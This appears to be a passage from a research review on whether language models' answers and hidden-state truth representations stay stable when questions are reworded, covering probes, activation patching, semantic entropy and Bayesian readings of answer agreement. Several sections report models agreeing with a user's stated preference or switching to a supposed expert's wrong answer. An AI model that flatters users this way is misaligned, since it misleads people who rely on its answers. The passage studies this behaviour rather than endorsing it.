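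Hasan and colleagues scored both kinds by the literal reading. Since nearly all replies from the stronger models were a plain "yes" or "no", the other reading simply turns every wrong answer into a right one:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not", literal reading | "Not", as a request to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 21% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 18% | 83% |
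| Gemma 4 12B | 78% | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63% | 30% | 70% |

When scored on the second reading, these models did at least as well as on the unambiguous questions. They probably understood "Is it not correct…?" as most people would, so their low scores are weak evidence of acquiescence. A test of stability should not treat the two questions as equivalent.

A tag at the end of a statement makes the asker's wish clearer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal choices such as a name for a cat. Both options were reasonable, and the model had to reply "yes" or "no". In the table, the percentages are the average share of "yes" replies:

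| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, "right?" made the models agree less, but the effect varied with the models' age. Compared with the first neutral question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Five of the six model families moved in this direction. The newer models seem to have learned to resist this particular phrasing rather than users' opinions in general. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

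The size of the effect also depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. "Right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" but by only 1.4 points compared with a question that named both options. A researcher using only one neutral wording could have reported either figure.

Parikh's results may not hold for facts. A model that answers "no" to a question about a cat's name may only be declining to rank two good names, but answering "no" to "Canberra is the capital of Australia, right?" is an error. The preference for "maybe?" over "right?" is also partly reasonable, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is true of either name.

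### Yes-bias in some models and no-bias in others

Even with the same questions, models can lean in opposite directions. Hasan and colleagues' results for ordinary, non-negated questions show this clearly. The values of d′ and c below follow from their accuracy figures:

| Model | "Yes" to valid inferences | "Yes" to invalid ones | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 61% | 1.15 | −0.86 |
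| Granite 3.2 8B | 41% | 9% | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 35% | 2.89 | −1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 13% | 2.36 | −0.06 |

Qwen3 8B and Granite 3.2 8B were about equally good at telling valid inferences from invalid ones, but Qwen leaned strongly towards "yes" and Granite towards "no". Sonnet 4.6 had higher sensitivity than Opus 4.7 and a much stronger bias. The calculation assumes that the valid and invalid inferences are comparable, which is only roughly true because they come from different logical patterns.

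The closest evidence on facts comes from *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They showed 14 models possible answers to TruthfulQA questions and asked in one version whether each answer was truthful and in another whether it was not truthful. A consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two questions. GPT-5 gave the same reply to both for 5.6% of the answers, GPT-4o for 8.5%, Llama-3.3 70B for 15.5% and Llama-3.1 8B for 23.7%.

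Across this and three other tasks, the Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the GPT models towards "no". Hwang and colleagues see this as a property of each model family, but the biases were small, at most 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 1.4 for GPT. Contradiction rates were much higher, which suggests that both families sometimes said "yes" to both versions and sometimes "no" to both, and that these errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

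The choice of baseline can also create a disagreement between studies. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, each time in the role of a particular survey respondent. The share of headlines judged positive depended on the form of the reply:

| Form of reply | Judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
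| Letters K and L | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3% |

Replacing ratings with letters lowered the share by 15 points, so the models gave more negative judgments even without the word "no". Asking whether the headline was negative then raised the share to 59.3%, because the models often answered "no" to that question too. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models favour both negative judgments and the word "no".

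Neutral headlines complicate the second conclusion. "No" is a natural reply to both questions when a headline is neither positive nor negative, even though the prompt defined "no" as "negative" in one question and "positive" in the other. The same models also opposed more value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", when given two possible replies than when given a rating scale. But replacing "yes" and "no" with 1 and 0 didn't consistently remove this difference, so the word "no" can't have been its main cause.

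Borderline cases could also explain why answers to questions about the meaning of words are so unstable. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), 15 models each judged 138 scenarios under nine versions of a yes/no question. Some versions only reversed the order of the answers or added a negation. All nine versions led to the same judgment in just 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. A single deviation is enough to fail this test, and it is often debatable whether an ordinary word covers an unusual case. Models would probably do much better on settled facts such as the capital of Australia.

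## Whether internal representations survive rewording

The tests described so far measure a model's replies or the probabilities behind them. If rewording a question changes the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney", these measurements don't show where the change began. The new wording may have altered the information the model computes about Australia, or the model may have computed the same information but produced a different word. Researchers examine the model's internal activations to distinguish these cases.

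### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the layer computes from the states below it. The last layer's hidden state for the final prompt token determines the probabilities of the next token. Researchers treat the numbers in a hidden state as the coordinates of a point, so they can measure how far apart two states are.

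A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as truth, from a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b.

To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model and choose w and b so that true statements get high scores and false ones low scores. The direction of w is often called a truth direction. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

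Internal representations can be stable in three ways, and one doesn't guarantee another. The model's internal state for a fact may stay nearly the same when the question is reworded. A probe may classify the fact the same way even though the state has changed, because changes perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w don't affect its score. Finally, the stable information may or may not cause the model's reply, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

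### How far the state for a fact moves

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured the movement directly. Their test set has 4,411 items, of which 2,592 are facts and the rest mathematical problems, with 76,766 questions in total. They compute a score called latent state stability (LSS) for each item:

1. Ask the original question and record the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They use the last quarter of the layers and convert the states to a common space.
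2. Ask for the same answer in four other kinds of prompt: paraphrases, different formats, different contexts and other languages. Average the states for each kind.
3. Remove the movement that all items share. For each kind of prompt, find the one combination of shifting, rotating and rescaling that best carries the states back to their original places. The item being measured plays no part in this fit.
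4. Measure how far the item still is from its original place, and divide by the typical distance between two items of the same type, such as two capitals.
5. Take the median over the kinds of prompt and average it over the layers. If the result is D, then LSS = 1/(1 + D).

Suppose that, after correction, the state for Australia's capital shifts by 0.3 times the typical distance between the states for two different capitals when the question is paraphrased, 0.5 times when its format changes, 0.7 times when its context changes and 1.2 times when its language changes. The median shift is 0.6, so LSS is 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.63. An LSS of 0.5 would mean that the median shift was as large as the typical distance between two capitals' states.

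A second score, knowledge topology stability (KTS), describes a whole group of facts. Shi and colleagues measure the distance between the model's internal states for every pair of capitals under one kind of prompt, rank the pairs from closest to farthest, and compare that ranking with the one from another kind of prompt. KTS is the average correlation between these rankings. If Australia's state is nearer to Canada's than to France's under the original question, it should still be nearer under a paraphrase, even if all three states have moved.

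A new kind of prompt mainly moves the representations of all the facts together. Correcting for this shared movement in step 3 removed 93.2% to 95.8% of the squared distance, leaving about a fifth to a quarter of the distance itself. The shared movement makes sense because the state at the end of the prompt also has to encode what kind of reply comes next, such as its language.

The movement that remained was still large compared with the distances between facts. These are the results for facts alone in the 16 models, with each row running from the smallest model to the largest:

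| Family (billions of parameters) | Accuracy (%) | LSS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 14, 32) | 76.6, 81.4, 82.5, 86.6 | 0.355, 0.407, 0.445, 0.394 |
| OLMo-2 (1, 7, 13, 32) | 59.9, 83.2, 86.5, 90.3 | 0.302, 0.455, 0.562, 0.440 |
| Gemma-3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | 65.3, 80.1, 80.7, 80.8 | 0.486, 0.559, 0.519, 0.586 |
| Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 70) | 63.0, 77.9, 71.9, 78.5 | 0.427, 0.546, 0.576, 0.638 |

The average LSS is below 0.5 in nine of the 16 models, so rewording typically moved a fact's internal state farther than the distance between the states for two different facts. Most answers still stayed correct, which is possible because many different states can produce the same word.

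The smallest model in each family was the least stable, but only the Llama family became more stable with every increase in size. The ranking of models also depends heavily on the method. When Shi and colleagues used the raw hidden states instead of the converted ones, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.47. The ranking of items within a model changed less, with a correlation of 0.82.

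The comparison within models is also more useful for predicting answers. Shi and colleagues took the items that a model answered correctly in the original wording. They set aside one kind of prompt, computed stability from the others, and measured accuracy on the kind they had set aside. For Qwen2.5-7B, that accuracy was 83.8% for items with stable states and 66.3% for items with unstable ones. It was 90.1% for the group with high KTS and 65.8% for the group with low KTS.

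Other differences between the items could explain the correlation between steady internal states and reliable answers. For example, a fact that appears often in the training data may have both a steadier state and a more reliable answer. The KTS comparison is also between whole relations, and some relations are easier than others, as Elazar and colleagues found with "capital of" and "owned by".

The internal scores also add little to predictions based on outputs. A classifier using only output features reached an AUROC of 0.715 in predicting which of Qwen2.5-7B's answers would fail. Adding LSS alone raised this to 0.717, and adding both stability scores raised it to 0.733.

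These results also do not isolate the effect of paraphrase. The accuracy figures pool all four kinds of prompt, and translation caused large losses in several model families. Leaving the paraphrases out of LSS hardly changed the ranking of items (a correlation of 0.97), so the score provides little evidence about how paraphrase alone affects a fact.

### Truth probes in new sentences

Even when an internal state moves this much, its classification as true or false could stay the same if the movement is mostly not along the truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early evidence, which was mixed. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explained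 this failure with a two-dimensional truth subspace instead of a single direction. Orgad and colleagues found that the truth directions for different tasks were almost unrelated.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that probes fail to generalize more because of the models than because of the probes themselves. They trained four kinds of probe on simple statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, which is a low threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, passed on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

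They also checked whether a probe could create the appearance of a truth direction by itself. On statements about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a copy of the model with random weights. The direction must therefore come from what the model learned in training.

Probes trained on statements also worked to some extent on questions paired with answers. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 64% of the wrong ones, which made it a weak filter.

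These tests use new topics, negation and question formats. Few studies test a probe on the same claim in different words, and their results conflict. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, about 7% lower than before the rewording. But the rewordings only added openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" to the answers.

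*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports much less stability under rewording. Its probes separated honest from dishonest models' states almost perfectly on the original TruthfulQA questions. When the researchers replaced words, restructured sentences or translated the questions into another language and back, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. The models had been trained further on wrong answers, which may have tied the difference between honest and dishonest states to particular phrasings, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

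A probe can fail on a new wording even if the model still has the information. If the new wording rotates all the states together, the probe's old direction no longer fits, but a new probe could still separate true statements from false ones. Adding the same vector to every state is less harmful because it changes every score by the same amount. This leaves AUROC within one wording unchanged, though it can push true statements below the probe's threshold.

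Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, dealt with this problem by training new probes on the altered text. They tested ten models on sentences that they had negated, translated, rearranged into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or altered with typos or stray punctuation. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. As perplexity rose, even the new probes became worse at separating true from false.

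Negation was an exception. When Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on negated statements, it did about as well as on the originals. So, at least in the model they tested, the earlier failures on negation may have occurred because the probes did not transfer.

The decline was about as steep on questions the models normally answered correctly, so a right answer on a benchmark did not imply a robust internal representation. But heavy typos can also make a name unrecognisable, so that the prompt itself lacks the information. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a better test but say these are hard to produce automatically. Their results show that truth probes can fail on strange text, but do not establish how much ordinary rewording matters.

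Adding a user's opinion to the question causes another kind of failure. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different option. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could barely detect when the model switched to the user's answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data, including these switches, it did well on everything. So one direction does work for every case, but training a probe on plain statements doesn't find it. The failure was milder in models without later training. In Llama-70B, a probe trained on four types of truth scored 0.74 on the switches in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Chat training seems to have moved the model's representation of this kind of error away from that of ordinary falsehood.

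### Familiarity instead of truth

A probe whose output stays the same across paraphrases may still not be tracking truth. True statements tend to be more common in text than false ones, and a model recalls well-known subjects more strongly than obscure ones. A probe could succeed by detecting either how common a statement is or how familiar its subject is. It would then label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but it might also label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, because Sydney and Australia often appear together.

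Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied errors like the one about Sydney. They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each one, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for right answers, they concluded that the model had relied on a learned association with the subject.

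The model gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 wrong answers based on associations and 7,381 other wrong answers. Detection methods, including probes, distinguished right answers from the other wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but from wrong answers based on associations with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not it is true.

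Part of this similarity follows from how the errors were sorted, since one group was chosen because its wrong answers depended on the subject as strongly as right answers do. But the similarity also appeared in measures not used in the sorting. For example, the internal states for the subject's name were about as large for these errors as for right answers, and smaller for the other errors.

The problem is worst for famous subjects. Among the most popular third of subjects, 14% of all answers were wrong answers based on associations, compared with 1% among the least popular. A probe is therefore more likely to misclassify a wrong answer as knowledge when the question is about a famous country than when it is about an obscure village.

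Negated statements, however, provide evidence that probes respond to more than familiar pairs of names. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is false but contains a familiar pair, while "Sydney is not the capital of Armenia" is true but contains an unfamiliar one. A probe that responded only to familiarity would rank false negated statements above true ones and score below 0.5. The probes that Bao and colleagues trained did better than that on all six topics in the strongest model.

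A probe can predict many of a model's errors just by learning which questions are hard for most models, so what it detects may not be specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) addresses this by comparing how well a model's correctness can be predicted from its own internal states and from other models. The model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but no advantage in mathematics.

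Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) also studied familiarity in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They collected true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Then they treated some of the fictional or invented statements as true and measured how many real facts no longer counted as true.

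They did this in two ways with 21 models. In one, they trained the probe again with the new labels. In the other, they put 100 of the statements in front of a question that asked the model whether a fact was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of previously accepted facts that the models no longer called true in the second version:

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
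|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The probes dropped far fewer facts, less than 2% for cities and less than 8% for word meanings. But the two tests change different things, so this gap doesn't show that the models' internal states are much steadier than their answers. In the prompting test, the model read 100 strange statements before it judged the fact. In the probing test, it read the fact alone, so its hidden states stayed exactly the same and only the probe's labels changed. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to the model's hidden states after it reads the 100 statements.

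The prompting results show that unfamiliar material disturbs a model's judgments more than familiar material does. The facts that models abandoned tended to involve rare, technical or ambiguous terms, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". None of the changes was a rewording, so the study is only indirect evidence about paraphrases.

### Right answers that a model does not give

If internal information can be steadier than answers, a model should sometimes give a wrong answer even though its hidden states favour the right one. *Inside-Out* provides the most careful evidence. It takes a set of right and wrong answers to a question and measures knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher.

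The researchers asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored the answers with a linear probe and with several methods that use only the model's output probabilities. In all three models, the probe ranked answers better than the best output-based method, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

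One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Output probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In this case, the probe did not simply follow the strongest association.

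Even here, the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer was correct, but its score was too low to classify it as more likely right than wrong. Ranking the right answer first is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than giving it a high score would be.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A preference for likely strings can't explain this. The correct answers in the probe's training data came from the model's greedy decoding, so a probe that had learned to detect likely strings would have ranked an answer the model never gave near the bottom.

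Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list.

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by averaging over all rewordings of a question, but its experiments used only one wording per question to save computation. They show that a model can hold information it doesn't express, but not whether the probe would give the same ranking if the question were reworded. The model might also output some of the hidden answers under another wording.

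*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap that persisted when the answer format changed. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 80 questions about whether one thing causes another, to be answered with yes/no, true/false, A/B or a Chinese equivalent of yes/no. In all four formats, the model's replies were right less than 40% of the time, far below what its hidden states would have allowed. However, the right reply was always affirmative and always came first, so a bias toward "no" or toward the second option could also explain the result.

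### Swapping states between wordings

A probe shows only that information is present in the hidden states. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change those states and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace a state from one run of the model with a state from another. If a model answers "Canberra" to the original question and "Sydney" to a rewording, they can copy a state from the first run into the second and check whether the answer changes to "Canberra".

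Shi and colleagues ran this test across their four kinds of prompt. They replaced the state at the last token of a changed prompt with the state from the original question. As a control, they used the state from a different item of the same type, such as another country's capital. The table shows how often the model recovered the right answer:

| Depth of the layer | State from the same item | State from a different item |
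|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

Which item the state came from made almost no difference in the middle of the model but determined the answer in the last quarter. This fits a common account of factual recall, also used by Cheang and colleagues, in which early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's own tokens, middle layers move it to the end of the prompt, and late layers turn it into a word. At 40–50% depth, the last token doesn't yet hold much about Australia, and later layers can still get the information from elsewhere in the prompt.

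The high figure for the last quarter of the layers is less impressive than it looks, because the closer a layer is to the output, the more a swap amounts to copying the finished answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) excluded the final layer from similar swaps on logic problems for this reason. The gap between 64% and 34% at intermediate depth is more informative, because the model still has computation to do after the swap.

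The swap also replaces the whole state, including the part that changes with every new kind of prompt. It shows that the late state carries the answer, but not that a steadier state would make the answer steadier. A researcher could test that by taking a prompt that led to a wrong answer, removing only the shift in the state specific to that fact, and checking whether the right answer returns. Removing an equally large shift in a random direction would be the control.

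Another causal test is steering, which adds a truth direction to the model's internal computation. According to Bao and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark found that their truth directions had strong effects when used this way. Ying and colleagues found much weaker effects when they steered Llama-8B on factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio of a right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio itself about 5% larger. The general direction, which had worked best for detecting falsehoods of every kind, lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

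Steering also had the largest effect on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and almost none where it preferred the wrong one. The general direction may combine several narrower ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest, and only the narrower ones may affect the output. If so, a probe based on the general direction could classify many kinds of statement consistently and accurately, even though that direction has little influence on the model's answer.

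## Agreement across rewordings as evidence of knowledge

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its hidden states, but anyone can reword a question and compare the answers. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in response to five different wordings, that agreement seems to be evidence that it knows the answer. Knowing a fact here means having the right answer, so a model can be consistent without knowing. The more often a model gives consistent answers about facts it doesn't know, the weaker the evidence from agreement is.

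### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds of knowing after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | known) / P(agreement | unknown).

Suppose a model knows 60% of a set of facts, and gives the same answer in every wording for 90% of the facts it knows and 30% of those it doesn't. Before checking for agreement, the odds that it knows a given fact are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Full agreement multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives odds of 4.5, or a probability of about 82%. Out of 1,000 facts, 540 known ones and 120 unknown ones get full agreement, and 540/660 is again about 82%.

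Disagreement is stronger evidence in this example. It occurs for 60 known facts and 280 unknown ones, so it lowers the probability of knowledge from 60% to 18%. The next table changes the assumptions:

| Facts known | Agreement if known | Agreement if unknown | Probability of knowledge after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
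| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The second row could describe a set of obscure questions, where a steady answer is still more likely wrong than right. The third could describe common misconceptions. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model may learn the error as firmly as it learns true facts. In the last row, the model has a default answer for everything it doesn't know, so agreement is no evidence of knowledge. A default can also come from the format. If a model prefers option A, it may give the same answer to every rewording of a multiple-choice question unless the options are moved.

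Adding more wordings helps only if the model's answers might differ on the new ones. Independent guesses would rarely match across twenty wordings, but if the 30% in the first row consists entirely of questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer, agreement across twenty wordings is no better evidence than agreement across two. In that case, the probability of knowledge could not rise above 0.60/0.72, or 83%, even if the model answered consistently on every fact it knew.

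### One right answer in six tries

Some researchers infer the opposite, that a single right answer among several wrong ones reveals knowledge the model usually fails to express. But a model that is guessing can produce the same pattern. If it has a 10% chance of being right on each of six independent tries, it has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of being right at least once.

The number of right answers is much more informative than whether there was one. This table compares the guesser with a model that knows the fact but recalls it on only half of its tries:

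| Result in six tries | Guesser | Unreliable recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | 47% | 98% | 2 |
| At least two right | 11% | 89% | 8 |
| At least three right | 1.6% | 66% | 41 |

A right answer on a single try has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so it is stronger evidence of knowledge than at least one right answer in six tries.

In practice, a model's replies to rewordings of the same question are not independent. *Hallucination-R1* tested GPT-5 on reworded versions of simple factual questions it had first answered correctly. With one set of rewordings, GPT-5 failed on 9.8% of the questions when the researchers tried a single rewording and on 25.3% when they tried five. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 40%. Guesses may also be correlated, and a guesser that repeats its first guess stays at 10% however many times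 someone asks. Researchers therefore need to measure the chance level rather than calculate it by assuming independence.

The study suggests that a model which answers a question correctly but fails when it is reworded may have the knowledge but express it unstably. The right answer may also have been a lucky guess, especially if the model is weak. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered only 11.9% of the questions in PopQA, a test about people and things of varying fame, and a single rewording reversed 30% of those right answers. If a third of the right answers were lucky guesses, those guesses alone could explain nearly all the reversals.

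To separate luck from failed recall, the researcher can sample new replies to the wording that succeeded. A model that can recall the fact under that wording should usually be right again, while the guesser will be right only 10% of the time. The replies must be sampled randomly, because greedy decoding would just repeat the lucky guess. As a second control, the researcher can give the model the same number of tries on similar questions whose answers it cannot know, such as questions about events after its training.

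In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) guard against luck in a similar way. They asked 13 models about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model has "encoded" a fact if it can supply the answer after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these questions follow the direction of the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

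Each question gets eight sampled replies, and more than half of the gradable ones must be right. The guesser from the earlier example would pass such a test about 0.04% of the time. A model that always made the same lucky guess would still pass, so Calderon and colleagues also tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the passage.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but did not know 26–34% of them without extended reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. It also made right answers more consistent across samples, which would not happen if it only made guesses more varied. These results are good evidence that many errors are failures of recall. The passages averaged about 116 words and may still have made some answers easier to infer.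 Testing passages about events after the models' training would show how often this happens.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the original text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests, although gains and losses could have cancelled out. Reverse questions and rare facts did cause clear losses, so a model's failure to "know" a fact in this study often had little to do with paraphrase.

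### Semantic entropy

To use agreement as evidence in free text, a researcher has to measure how much the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a widely used method:

1. Sample several answers to one prompt. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgment.
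3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the groups c.

P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the share of samples that fall in the group is used instead.

Suppose ten replies to a question about Australia's capital consist of "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Grouping the replies by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.80. Treating each distinct string as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.56. Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten replies named the same city and 2.30 if each named a different one.

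Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to find confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, low entropy over meanings predicted right answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over strings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698.

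The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some replies and 1 October 1998 in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

The models in that study, such as Llama 2, are now old, and later results are less consistent. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models' answers may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain, which could explain such weak results. Agreement would then be common even for facts a model doesn't know, lowering the likelihood ratio.

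### Repeating a question or rewording it

Farquhar and colleagues repeated one prompt and suggested rewording it as an extension. The two methods can detect different problems. Suppose one model, asked for Australia's capital, gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 under every wording. Repeating any one wording will soon produce another city. A second model gives Canberra 0.98 under one wording and Sydney 0.98 under another. Repeating either wording makes this model look certain, and the conflict appears only when the question is reworded.

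Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the methods with a fixed number of replies from GPT-3.5. These are the AUROC values for semantic entropy on two sets of general-knowledge questions:

| Replies | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six to one wording | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| One to each of six wordings | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| Twelve to one wording | 0.801 | 0.611 |
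| Three to each of four wordings | 0.831 | 0.624 |

On TriviaQA, six replies to different wordings of a question were as useful as twelve replies to the same wording. With a related measure and twelve replies, spreading the replies over six wordings raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. This fits the idea that later training makes replies to any one prompt more uniform, so repeating the prompt reveals less.

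Cox and colleagues also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because more of the variation in its replies is between wordings. Their measure doesn't support this well. It gives 50% to a question whose replies are all the same, and a chat model probably has more such questions. With two replies per wording, a model unaffected by wording would also score 50%. In that setting, the difference between the two versions nearly disappeared (53.5% against 52.8% on TriviaQA).

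Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for rewording in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, a study mainly of mathematics. They tested whether one model's inconsistency predicted how many other models would fail on a problem. Disagreement among the model's answers to seven versions of a problem correlated with difficulty at 0.557 and 0.532 on two sets of problems, compared with 0.508 and 0.509 for semantic entropy. The relation held even among problems that the model had answered correctly, so disagreement can indicate that a question is hard even when the model's answer is right. But the seven versions included a Chinese translation and new layouts, and replies from which the software could not extract an answer counted as disagreement. The advantage may therefore not come from paraphrase.

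### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

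A confidence score can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A method that assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its ECE is 0.45 because the wrong answers get far too much confidence. A method that assigns 0.5 to every answer has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

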